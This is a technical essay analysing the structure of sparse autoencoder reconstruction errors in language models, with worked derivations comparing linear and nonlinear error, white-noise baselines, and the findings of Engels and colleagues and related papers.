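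A high R² for the error vector also doesn't mean that the SAE is good. An SAE that always outputs zero has the error e(x) = x, which a linear map predicts perfectly. As an SAE improves, it removes some of the linearly predictable error, so it makes sense that R² is lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents.

The paper's abstract gives much simpler figures, with a linear function predicting about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. These figures fit layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where R² is 30–72% for the vector and 86–95% for the squared length. An earlier version of the paper took its main figures from that layer alone. The journal version gives wider ranges, from more layers and models, but keeps the same summary. "About half" therefore fairly describes a typical SAE at one well-studied layer, but it could be far off for any particular SAE.

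### Linear error, nonlinear error and nonlinear FVU

Once the best matrix b is known, it divides the SAE error into two parts:

linear error = b·x

nonlinear error = e(x) − b·x

(The earlier version of the paper prints these two definitions the wrong way round.) The nonlinear FVU is the fraction of the activations' variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error back to the SAE's reconstruction:

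nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²( x, Sae(x) + b·x )

In a small example that can be worked out by hand, the activations have two coordinates. The first is 0, 3 or 6 and the second is 0 or 2, with all six combinations equally common. The SAE has a bias of (1, 1) and a single latent, which points along the first coordinate. The latent's threshold lies between 3 and 6, so it does not fire when that coordinate is 3. When the coordinate is 6, the latent fires with value 6, and adding the bias gives a reconstruction of (7, 1).

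| | Activation | Reconstruction | SAE error | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0, 3, 6 | 1, 1, 7 | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 2, −1 |
| Second coordinate | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The error in the second coordinate is that coordinate minus 1, so a linear map predicts it exactly. The error in the first coordinate rises and then falls, and the best straight line through it is flat. The variance of the activations is 6 + 1 = 7, and the mean squared error is 2 + 1 = 3. The total FVU is therefore 3/7 ≈ 0.43, of which 1/7 ≈ 0.14 is linear and 2/7 ≈ 0.29 is nonlinear.

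In this example, a third of the squared error is linear, but the average R² across coordinates is (0 + 1)/2 = 50%, because averaging gives both coordinates the same weight however large their errors are. The published R² values are also averages across coordinates, so they need not equal the linear share of the squared error. The squared length of the error is 2, 5 or 2, depending on the first coordinate, and no linear function predicts it better than a constant does. The R² for error size is therefore zero, even though part of the error vector is perfectly predictable.

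In the example, total FVU is the sum of the linear and nonlinear parts. This holds generally for a least-squares fit with an intercept, apart from small differences between the fitting and test samples and any constant offset in the SAE's error. Engels and colleagues fitted curves for total and nonlinear FVU at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60. At a width of 131,072 latents, the curves give a total FVU of about 0.25 and a nonlinear FVU of 0.12. The linear error accounts for the other 0.13, or 51% of the SAE error. The same calculation gives about 61% at 16,384 latents and 44% at about a million. These percentages are rough, since Engels and colleagues describe the two parts as approximately equal for the 16,384-latent SAE.

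"Nonlinear" should not be taken to mean "random". The nonlinear error is a fixed function of the activation, like the SAE error as a whole, and its definition ties it closely to the SAE. Let B be the best linear map from x to the SAE's output Sae(x). The best linear prediction of x is x itself, so the best linear prediction of the error x − Sae(x) is x − B·x. Subtracting this from the error gives

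nonlinear error = (x − Sae(x)) − (x − B·x) = B·x − Sae(x)

The nonlinear error is thus the part of the SAE's output that is not linear in x, with its sign reversed. In the table, the best straight-line fit to the outputs 1, 1 and 7 has the values 0, 3 and 6, and subtracting the outputs from these values gives the nonlinear errors −1, 2 and −1. A purely linear method such as PCA would have no nonlinear error, however badly it reconstructed the activations. The nonlinear FVU does not measure the amount of noise in a language model's activations, since it would change if a different SAE were trained on them.

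Nonlinear FVU is also hard to compare between models, because it is a share of the activations' total variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction holds almost all of the variance. The SAEs in that study explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Even if all of their error were nonlinear, their nonlinear FVU would be only 0.0004. The R² for the error vector avoids this problem because it measures the share of the error's own variance that can be predicted.

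### Is the linear error just shrinkage?

The linear error could just be shrinkage, which L1 penalties cause in many older SAEs. If an SAE's output were 0.9·x, its error would be 0.1·x, and a linear map would predict that error perfectly without revealing anything the SAE had failed to learn. Engels and colleagues had reason to check for shrinkage, because the reconstructions of the Gemma Scope SAEs are about 10% shorter than the activations.

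They tested whether shrinkage alone explains the linear error by measuring the cosine similarity between that error and the activation. Shrinkage alone would give a value close to 1, but the value was only about 0.5. So about a quarter of the linear error's squared length (0.5² = 0.25) lies along the activation. The rest is perpendicular to the activation, so rescaling the activation could not produce it.

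Even that quarter might not be shrinkage. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the SAE returns (2, 0), getting the first coordinate exactly right and leaving out the second. Its output is 11% shorter than the activation, and its error, (0, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the activation. Both numbers are close to what Engels and colleagues measured, so an SAE that leaves out part of the activation could produce them without any shrinkage.

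O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found similar evidence in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They calculated the scaling factor that, applied to an SAE's whole output, would make it fit the activations best. For the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested, this factor was close to 1, so making the outputs longer would hardly improve the fit.

### The same tests on SAEs for medical text

*Resurrecting the Salmon* mainly tests whether SAEs work better when trained on a single subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. They repeated the regressions for error size and for the error vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and compared their SAEs with those from Gemma Scope, which Google had trained on much broader text. Their widths ranged from 16,384 to about a million latents, and their L0 from 20 to about 650.

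The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance. Both the size and the direction of their errors were less predictable than those of the Gemma Scope SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs had learned linear structure that the general ones missed. This agrees with Engels and colleagues' finding that, across widths, SAEs with smaller errors also had less predictable error vectors.

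The paper on medical SAEs is less clear about the error that remains. It describes the nonlinear remainder as smaller but also reports a higher nonlinear FVU. It defines nonlinear FVU as a share of the activations' variance, not of the error, so a higher value means more nonlinear error relative to the activations. The total error can still be smaller if the linear part fell by more than the nonlinear part rose. In that case, training on medical text reduced only the linear error.

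The experiment supports the basic finding, since the Gemma Scope SAEs again left a substantial amount of linearly predictable error in a comparison based on medical text. But it used a model and a layer that Engels and colleagues had already studied, so it is weak evidence about other models. It also shows that the predictable share of the error depends on the text used to train the SAE, not just on the layer. A generator that copied one published R² would therefore imitate one kind of SAE on one kind of text. Together, the two papers cover three language models from 2024, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, and two types of SAE, JumpReLU and TopK.

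## Would white noise also produce predictable error?

White noise can produce an SAE error that a linear map predicts about as well as it predicts the real one. This is possible even though white noise does not depend on the signal, because Engels and colleagues predicted the error from the activation, which would include the noise. In a direction that no feature uses, the activation would be pure noise, so copying it would predict the error. An R² of about one half for the error vector is therefore weak evidence against white noise. The size of the error is a better test, though it also has a limitation.

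### The best linear guess of the noise

The following illustrative derivation assumes that the activation is x = s + n, where the signal s and the noise n are independent and have mean zero. It also assumes that the SAE is ideal and returns exactly s, so its error is n.

Choose coordinates along the principal directions of the signal, in which its covariance matrix is diagonal, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d. White noise has variance σ² in each of them. Along direction i, the activation xᵢ = sᵢ + nᵢ has variance λᵢ + σ², and its covariance with the noise is σ², because the signal contributes nothing. The best linear guess of the noise is the covariance divided by the variance, times xᵢ:

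n̂ᵢ = σ² / (λᵢ + σ²) · xᵢ

The other coordinates don't help, since they are uncorrelated with both xᵢ and nᵢ. The guess has variance σ⁴/(λᵢ + σ²), which is a share σ²/(λᵢ + σ²) of the noise variance. Averaging over directions gives

R² = (1/d) Σᵢ σ² / (λᵢ + σ²)

Engels and colleagues averaged over the model's own coordinates instead of principal directions. For white noise this makes no difference, because the noise variance is the same in every coordinate system.

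Here is the formula at work in four dimensions, with signal variances of 9, 4, 1 and 0 and noise variance 1:

| Direction | Signal variance | Noise variance | Predicted part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

R² is 1.8/4 = 0.45. The activations have a total variance of 18, so the total FVU is 4/18 ≈ 22% and the nonlinear FVU is 2.2/18 ≈ 12%. There is nothing in the error for the SAE to learn, but a researcher who saw only these numbers might conclude that nearly half of the error is linear structure that the SAE failed to learn.

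Neither part of the error is white any more. The predicted part is strongest where the signal is weak, and the remainder where it is strong. A difference in character between linear and nonlinear error therefore doesn't prove that they have different origins.

The same mathematics is well known in work on removing noise from data. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) derives the best linear estimate of the signal for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Since n = x − s, estimating the signal is equivalent to estimating the noise, and the paper's formula for the leftover error, σ² Tr[Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹], gives the 2.2 in the table. Here Σ is the signal's covariance, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. The paper also shows that the answer depends only on means and covariances, so it holds for sparse signals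 as well as Gaussian ones.

Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime*, give the version for noise of any covariance, which dates from the 1940s and is called the Wiener filter. They also calculate how much the leftover error grows when the filter is learned from a limited number of samples. For Gaussian data and white noise, it grows by a factor of κ/(κ − 1), where κ is the number of samples per dimension. Engels and colleagues had about 42 samples per dimension for Gemma 2 9B, so the factor would be only about 1.02.

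### Can an SAE return the signal exactly?

The assumption of an ideal SAE is strong, because no SAE could come close to meeting it if the signal were Gaussian. Wang and Pehlevan note that the best estimate of a Gaussian signal in white noise is linear, and an SAE that produced this estimate would have a purely linear error, with a nonlinear FVU of zero.

Sparse signals are easier to separate from noise. Suppose the signal in direction 1 is a feature that fires on 1% of samples, always at strength 30. Its variance is about 9, as in the table, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 would almost never hide it, so a simple threshold would recover it almost perfectly. If the strength varied, the coefficients would absorb a little noise, as in the first section. With 60 active latents in 3,584 dimensions, they would absorb about 1.7% of the noise, as long as the signal determined which latents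 were active. They could absorb more if latents were active because they fit the noise.

An L1 penalty discourages an SAE from reconstructing such noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) studies an idealised case in which the dictionary could represent a high-dimensional component exactly. The penalty still suppresses that component, because each of its many small coefficients adds to the penalty, and favours a stable cue that needs only one coefficient. The paper is about reasoning, but the argument applies equally to noise spread thinly over many directions.

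### Noise shaped like the signal is harder to predict

When coloured noise has the same principal directions as the signal and variance νᵢ in direction i, the predictable share of the noise in that direction is νᵢ/(λᵢ + νᵢ). In general, the best linear map is Σ_n(Σ_s + Σ_n)⁻¹. The next table uses the same signal and total amount of noise as the example and changes only the shape of the noise. R² here is the share of the noise's total variance that the map predicts.

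| Noise | Variances | R² | Total FVU | Nonlinear FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 | 22% | 12% |
| Shaped like the signal | 2.57, 1.14, 0.29, 0 | 0.22 | 22% | 17% |
| Only where there is no signal | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 22% | 0% |

White noise is twice as predictable as noise shaped like the signal. Noise is predictable when it lies in a direction with no signal, and a quarter of white noise's variance lies in such a direction.

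Noise shaped like the signal is in fact the least predictable kind. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ νᵢ)² ≤ [Σ νᵢ² / (λᵢ + νᵢ)] · [Σ (λᵢ + νᵢ)]

and dividing both sides by the last bracket and by Σ νᵢ shows that R² can never be less than the total FVU. Equality requires the noise to be proportional to the signal. So under the two assumptions, an SAE that misses 25% of the variance must have an error that is at least 25% linear, whatever the noise looks like. The right baseline for a measured R² is therefore well above zero.

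How far R² rises above the total FVU depends on how unequal the signal variances are. With 3,584 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 9B, and enough white noise for a total FVU of 25%, R² is 0.25 if the signal has equal variance in every direction. R² is about 0.30 if the variance falls with rank i as 1/√i. If it falls as 1/i, R² is about 0.53 and the nonlinear FVU is 12%. At the same total FVU, the fitted curves for layer 20 give almost the same values, an R² of 0.51 and a nonlinear FVU of 12%. White noise can therefore reach the published values without an extreme signal. The match isn't evidence that the real error is white noise, because the 1/i spectrum is an arbitrary choice.

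Real activations have unequal variances. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports their effective dimensionality, which equals the number of dimensions when all directions have equal variance and falls as the variances become less equal. In the middle layer of GPT-2, the residual stream (the activations that a model passes from layer to layer) has an effective dimensionality of 656 out of 768. The figure is 990 out of 2,560 in Qwen3-4B and, depending on the text, 2,000 or 3,140 out of 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. The predictability of white noise would therefore differ between models, and between texts for the same model.

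An experiment by Engels and colleagues supports the derivation. They used the outputs of a Gemma Scope SAE as artificial activations, so they knew the true sparse sum, and passed these back through the SAE with some latents removed. They then added varying amounts of Gaussian noise to either the artificial activations or the SAE's output. From the regressions they estimated a dense component, which is the linear error that would remain even with no features missing, and an introduced error, which comes from the SAE itself. The table shows how closely these estimates followed the added noise.

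| Correlation with | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Noise in the activations showed up mainly as linear error, even though it was Gaussian and unrelated to the features. Noise in the output showed up as nonlinear error, because the activation does not contain it, so no regression on the activation can predict it. The linear share most directly shows where noise enters. Engels and colleagues point out that the correlation of 0.14 may mean that some nonlinear error comes from the dense component. The derivation gives a reason to expect this, since white noise leaves an unpredictable remainder wherever there is signal.

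### The size of white noise is unpredictable

White Gaussian noise has almost the same length on every sample. Its squared length divided by σ² is the sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussian variables, which has mean d and variance 2d. The standard deviation is √(2/d) times the mean, or about 5% of it for d = 768 and 2.4% for d = 3,584.

A linear function of the activation cannot predict even this small variation. The vectors n and −n are equally likely and have the same squared length, so the covariance between n and its squared length is zero. The signal doesn't help either, because it is independent of the noise. The best linear prediction is therefore a constant, which gives an R² of 0. Engels and colleagues found an R² between 0.70 and 0.95 for most SAEs, which rules out independent white Gaussian noise as a description of the whole error.

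The argument uses only independence and symmetry, so it also applies to coloured Gaussian noise. Confining the noise to 77 dimensions would raise the spread of its squared length to √(2/77) ≈ 16%, but R² would still be 0. So replacing white noise with coloured noise in a generator would not reproduce the published result for error size.

A nonlinear function could do better than a linear one. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) considers a known data point mixed with Gaussian noise of unknown level t, and finds that, given the noisy vector, t has a variance of only about t²/(2d). The relative uncertainty is 1/√(2d) for the level and twice that, again √(2/d), for the squared level. So if the noise level varied from token to token, a high-dimensional activation could contain precise information about it. Whether a linear regression could use this information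 depends on whether the noise level also varies with the signal.

Suppose the noise variance depends on the activation, as in the first section's example, where it was 0.01 on weak samples and 0.07 on strong ones. At d = 768, if a linear function of the activation can separate weak samples from strong ones, R² for the squared length is about 0.99. R² for the error vector is the same as for white noise with variance 0.04, because that regression depends only on covariances. Noise with entirely random directions could therefore match both published results, provided its size followed the activation. The result for error size is evidence against a fixed noise level, but it is little evidence about whether the noise is larger in some directions than in others.

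A high R² also doesn't rule out a large amount of white noise mixed with something else. Suppose half of the error's energy is white noise in 3,584 dimensions and the other half comes from missed features, whose squared length a linear map can predict (the next section explains why). If that squared length has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean and the map predicts it perfectly, R² for the squared length of the whole error is still about 0.86. With a standard deviation of 30%, it is about 0.98. White noise adds nearly the same amount to the squared length of every error, so it has little effect on R², which measures how much of the variation is predicted.

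The finding that small and large SAEs have large errors on the same tokens does not rule out white noise. If two ideal SAEs read the same noisy activation, they both leave out the same noise n, so their errors are the same size.

### Three further comparisons

The most direct test of whether the error is white noise is to check whether its covariance matrix is σ²I. Engels and colleagues do not report the error's variance by direction, although it could be calculated from the data they used. Even for white noise, the measured variance would differ slightly between directions because the sample is finite. With N independent samples in d dimensions, the measured variances along the principal directions range from about (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))² times the true value. For 247,200 samples in 3,584 dimensions, that is 0.77 to 1.26. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the real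 range would be somewhat wider, but a direction with ten times the average variance would be clear evidence against white noise.

If white noise makes up 25% of the activations' variance, every direction must have at least a quarter of the average variance per direction. A single direction with less would rule out that much white noise.

The alignment between the linear error and the activation is less informative than it first seems. For an ideal SAE with independent noise, the cosine similarity, calculated from averages over all samples, is

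cosine ≈ √(total FVU / R²)

where R² is again the share of the error's total variance. In the four-dimensional example, this gives 0.70 for white noise, 1 for noise shaped like the signal and 0.47 for noise in the direction without signal. But the same formula holds for any SAE whose fit would not improve if its output were rescaled, whatever its error consists of. Once the FVU and R² are known, the alignment adds nothing new. The measured value of about 0.5 does rule out noise shaped exactly like the signal. At a total FVU of 0.25 and an R² of 0.51, the formula gives 0.70, which is higher than 0.5. The measured value is not specific to that SAE, and it may also be lower because real activations have a nonzero mean, which the formula leaves out.

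Comparing SAEs of different widths gives a clearer result, because noise in the activations does not depend on width, so an ideal SAE's error would not change. In the real SAEs, total error and R² for the error vector both fall as width increases. At the two middle layers with the most SAEs, nonlinear FVU stays roughly constant for a given L0, while at other layers it falls somewhat. A larger dictionary must therefore be able to learn at least part of the real error.

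The rest could still be white noise. In direction 2 of the example, the signal has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1. If the SAE has not learned the feature there, its error in that direction is the whole activation, which has variance 5 and is all linear. Once it learns the feature, the error variance falls to 1, of which 0.2 is linear and 0.8 nonlinear. Learning the feature therefore reduces the total error but increases the nonlinear error, even though the noise is unchanged. This could explain the higher nonlinear FVU of the medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained, but so could mistakes by the SAEs themselves.

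The table below compares five models of the error with the published measurements. The numbers for noise models come from the four-dimensional example, and all but the last model assume an ideal SAE. "Own subspace" means a dense component in directions that the sparse features don't use. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues) proposes a similar component, which is dense and confined to a few dimensions. Missed features that fire independently of the learned ones have the same effect on the vector regression as coloured noise with the same covariance, but their size is predictable.

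| Model of the error | R², error vector | R², squared length | Error variance by direction | Alignment with x | Effect of a wider SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian | 0.45 | 0 | equal | 0.70 | none |
| Coloured Gaussian, shaped like the signal | 0.22 | 0 | follows the signal | 1 | none |
| Dense Gaussian, own subspace | 1 | 0 | zero outside the subspace | 0.47 | none |
| Signal-dependent size, random direction | 0.45 | up to nearly 1 | equal | 0.70 | none |
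| Missed features | depends on overlap with learned features | high | follows the missed features | depends on FVU and R² | error shrinks |
| Measured by Engels and colleagues | 0.15 to 0.72 | mostly 0.70 to 0.95 | not reported | about 0.5 | total error and vector R² fall |

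## What is the error made of?

Engels and colleagues describe the SAE error as a sum of features the SAE has missed, a dense component, and the SAE's own mistakes. They think missed features and the dense component make up most of the linear error, and the SAE's mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error. Their experiments fit this account but are far from ruling out others, because an SAE's mistakes can be purely linear and missed features can produce nonlinear error.

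### The three-part model

The model starts from the assumption that some of a language model's features are directions and others may not be. Everything that is not a sparse sum of directions goes into a term called Dense(x). It could be Gaussian noise, features with a nonlinear form, or anything else that doesn't fit into a few dimensions:

x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + Dense(x)

Engels and colleagues assume that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, with slightly wrong directions d̂ᵢ and strengths ĉᵢ, and that it learns nothing of Dense(x). Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves

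x − Sae(x) = Σ_{i>m} cᵢdᵢ + Dense(x) + Σ_{i≤m} (cᵢdᵢ − ĉᵢd̂ᵢ)

The terms on the right are the missed features, the dense component and the introduced error. (The paper defines introduced error with the opposite sign, which makes no difference to its size.)

Connecting these terms to the regressions takes two more assumptions. The first is that the missed features and the dense component lie in directions that the learned features don't use, so a linear map can pick out those directions and recover both terms exactly. The second is that the introduced error has no linear part. Under both assumptions, the nonlinear error equals the introduced error. If the directions overlap, the regression recovers less, and the nonlinear error is only an upper limit on the introduced error.

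Engels and colleagues acknowledge that introduced error could be partly linear, in which case their method would overestimate the dense component. Shrinkage or wrong directions could cause this. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study an SAE with a single latent and two features at right angles, where feature 2 fires only when feature 1 does. In one of their settings, feature 1 fires alone on 30% of samples and both fire on 10%, always at strength 1. They found that the loss is lowest when the latent points somewhere between the two features, which they call hedging.

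The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an SAE that uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, with no biases or sparsity penalty. A latent along feature 1 leaves a mean squared error of 0.10. The best latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with feature 1 and 0.29 with feature 2, and leaves an error of 0.07. The introduced error has a mean squared length of about 0.04, but it partly cancels the missed feature, which is why the total is only 0.07. The latent's output is the projection of the activation onto the latent's direction, which is a linear operation, so the nonlinear error is zero. By the rule above, this SAE would have made no mistakes, despite the error it introduced.

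The assumption that an SAE learns nothing of the dense component also has exceptions. An SAE can reconstruct some dense structure exactly, but this uses up latents that could have represented sparse features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves this for a single direction.

### Why missed features could have a predictable size

The model also has to account for how predictable the size of the error is. If features are at right angles and each is either off or on at a fixed strength, a linear function gives the squared length exactly. This works because a strength c that can only be 0 or s satisfies c² = s·c, which is linear in c. Some variation in strength makes the fit only slightly worse. For rare features with a mean strength of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, similar to those in SynthSAEBench, R² is still about 0.99.

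If the features are not exactly at right angles, the squared length gains cross terms:

‖x‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ² + Σ_{i≠j} cᵢcⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)

The cross terms are small when the features are nearly orthogonal. Suppose that on average about 60 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in 3,584 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 9B. The number of active features then has a standard deviation of about √60 ≈ 7.7, while the cross terms have a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

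A second problem remains even when the features are nearly orthogonal. The prediction aᵀx is right only if a has the correct dot product with every feature, but a has only as many entries as the activation. If n equally common features fire independently and have random directions in d dimensions, R² is at most about d/n. With twice as many features as dimensions, the prediction leaves at least about half of the variation unexplained.

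Unequal frequencies make the squared length of a sum of features easier to predict if the sum includes the common features, but not if it contains only rare ones. With 131,072 independent features in 3,584 dimensions, and frequencies that fall with rank i as 1/i, R² for the squared length of the whole sum is about 0.57. If an SAE has learned the 16,384 most common features perfectly, R² for the squared length of the remainder is only about 0.02. Missed features can therefore explain the measured values of 0.70 to 0.95 only if they lie mostly outside the directions that common features use, or fire together with features that a linear map can read. The second is plausible in language, where a passage on an unusual subject probably activates many rare features at once.

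Real dictionaries seem to be more favourable than random ones. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 131,000 latents and fitted a vector, a, to predict the squared length of the SAE's output from the output itself. With its bias removed, the output was a sparse sum of known directions. The dot product of a with each latent's direction was roughly equal to that latent's average activation, as expected from their argument.

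### Testing the method on known errors

Engels and colleagues tested the model on artificial activations made from an SAE's own output. Their estimates of the dense component and the introduced error closely followed the amounts of Gaussian noise they had added. They used an SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 68, and imitated narrower SAEs by hiding some of its latents. They plotted the explained variance against the number of hidden latents, with and without the linear error added back.

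When they added the linear error back, the curve was flat, and the variance left unexplained was their estimate of the introduced error. Without the linear error, the explained variance rose as they hid fewer latents and levelled off below the flat line. The remaining gap between the two curves was their estimate of the dense component.

The high correlations in the previous section (0.98 and 0.90) mean that the estimates rise and fall with the true amounts, but not that they are the right size, since an estimate that was always half the true amount would have a correlation of 1. A bigger limitation is that Gaussian noise stood in for both unknown parts.

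White noise is a favourable choice for the dense component because a linear map predicts it better than it predicts noise shaped like the signal (45% against 22% in the earlier four-dimensional example). If the real dense component uses the same directions as the sparse features, the method would count most of it as introduced error.

Using Gaussian noise to simulate introduced error also favours the method, because a linear map cannot predict noise added to the SAE's output. Real introduced error is a function of the activation, and in the hedging example it was entirely linear. Hiding latents also leaves the remaining directions unchanged, whereas an SAE trained with fewer latents would have learned different ones. The test therefore shows that the method can distinguish noise in the activations from noise in the output, but not that it can distinguish missed features from the errors that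 missing them causes in other latents.

The same test failed on sums of random vectors, where the explained variance formed a parabola that dipped in the middle even without noise. Engels and colleagues imitated an SAE on these sums by leaving out some of the vectors instead of training one.

The formula for predicting noise from the previous section suggests why random vectors behave differently from SAE directions. Suppose the missing vectors hold a share f of the variance and spread it over the directions in the same proportions as the other vectors do. The missing part then behaves like noise shaped like the signal, for which R² equals the total FVU, here f. The regression predicts a share f of the missing part and leaves

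nonlinear FVU = f(1 − f)

This is a parabola that peaks at 25% when half of the variance is missing. Nothing in these data is dense, and the imitation SAE adds no error on the vectors it keeps, so all of this nonlinear error comes from missed features. The method worked on real SAE directions presumably because the hidden latents used partly different directions from the rest.

Complete overlap does not fit the real SAEs either. In the fitted curves for layer 20, total FVU falls from about 0.31 at 16,384 latents to about 0.21 at a million, while nonlinear FVU stays near 0.12. With complete overlap and no other source of error, nonlinear FVU would fall from about 0.21 to 0.17. Engels and colleagues infer from the constant nonlinear FVU that the missed features must be in the linear error, since only the linear error shrinks as an SAE learns more features. They also found that the nonlinear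 error on each of 100 tokens stayed mostly the same size as SAEs grew wider.

### How the linear and nonlinear errors differ

If the nonlinear error contains fewer missed features than the linear error, the two should behave differently. Engels and colleagues first tried to predict the squared length of each error from the activation, for all 329 SAEs. The nonlinear error was notably harder to predict. They conclude that the nonlinear error is probably not a sparse sum of features.

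The linear error has an advantage in this test, though. It is b·x, so if x is a sum of features that switch on and off, b·x is a sum of transformed features that switch on and off at the same times. Its squared length could therefore be predictable even if it contains nothing the SAE missed. The prediction of squared length was almost perfect for x itself, which Engels and colleagues consider encouraging for the idea that activations are sums of features.

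A large average activation could have the same effect without any sparse features. If x is a fixed vector μ plus white Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the squared length contains the linear term 2μ·n, and

R² = 2‖μ‖² / (2‖μ‖² + dσ²)

This is 0.89 if the fixed vector has four times the energy of the noise. The near-perfect score for x is therefore weak evidence for sparsity.

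Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the errors themselves. They chose an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens. The FVU was about 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error. The difference is in the direction they expected, but it is small and based on only one SAE per error.

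The new SAE's 41% explained variance on nonlinear error is better evidence of whether that error is white noise than the difference is. A dictionary of 16,384 random directions, with the best 60 chosen for each sample, would explain only about 15% of the variance of white noise in 3,584 dimensions. Unless the new SAE had many more than 60 active latents, the nonlinear error has structure that white noise lacks. Some of this structure may come from the original SAE. As shown earlier, the nonlinear error equals a linear function of x minus the original SAE's output, so the new SAE could explain some of it by relearning the old dictionary.

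Engels and colleagues also compared how easy the new latents were to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, then used the explanation to predict whether the latent would fire on other text. Across 1,000 random latents from each SAE, latents from SAEs trained on linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher. Such scores are a poor guide to whether a latent is a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while keeping parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90.

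Both parts of the error also affect the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so that comparison does not separate them.

Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They kept the dictionaries of SAEs from layer 20 and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good set of latents for each activation separately. It used as many latents on each token as the original SAE. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear FVU hardly changed. They suggest that the search mainly corrected simple linear errors such as shrinkage. So the encoder's choice of latents causes little of the nonlinear error, at least as far as gradient pursuit can improve on that choice. The SAE's dictionary could still cause much of it, because the search used the same dictionary.

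A language model builds each layer's activation by adding the outputs of its attention and feed-forward steps to the previous layer's activation. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of these three components to predict the error at layer 20, and could predict 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the whole error. So part of the nonlinear error is related to sparse features elsewhere in the model, which would be surprising if that error were only independent noise that entered with the activation. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is defined using that reconstruction.

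### Errors that come from the SAE

Experiments on noise-free data, such as the one by Korznikov and colleagues, show that introduced error can be large even without a dense component. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs with logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the true firings as labels. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, and the best SAE reached about 0.88. Since a linear classifier can read these features from the activations almost perfectly, the SAEs' errors do not come from missing information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the errors to the SAEs' designs and training.

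There is also a theoretical reason to expect such errors. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the usual loss, which measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activation, with a loss that measures how well it reconstructs the true feature strengths. The gap between the two losses vanishes when the features are extremely sparse, but in general an SAE can reconstruct the activation well without reconstructing the feature strengths well.

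The mistakes seem to be mainly in the dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using noise-free sparse sums with up to 10,000 features. They used FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each sample. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the feature strengths with an MCC of at least 0.95 at every size. MCC here compares strengths, not directions. With an SAE's dictionary, FISTA did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder, because the dictionary's directions were wrong.

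Gradient pursuit, a better search method, also gained little on real activations. That would be expected if the dictionary were the problem, but also if the remaining error were noise. The dictionary problem is not limited to SAEs. A classical method that learned its own dictionary with FISTA did well with up to 500 features, but its MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000.

An SAE learns wrong directions when it has too few latents or too few active latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging, in which latents mix in features that the SAE lacks room for, in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had been hedging, the new latents should take over the mixed-in features, and the old directions should shift along the new ones. They measured this shift and subtracted the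 shift along random directions. The difference was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero at every width up to the largest, 65,536.

Widening an SAE therefore adds features it had missed and also corrects its existing latents. Some of the resulting fall in linear error could be a fall in introduced error, so it does not show how much of the linear error consisted of missed features.

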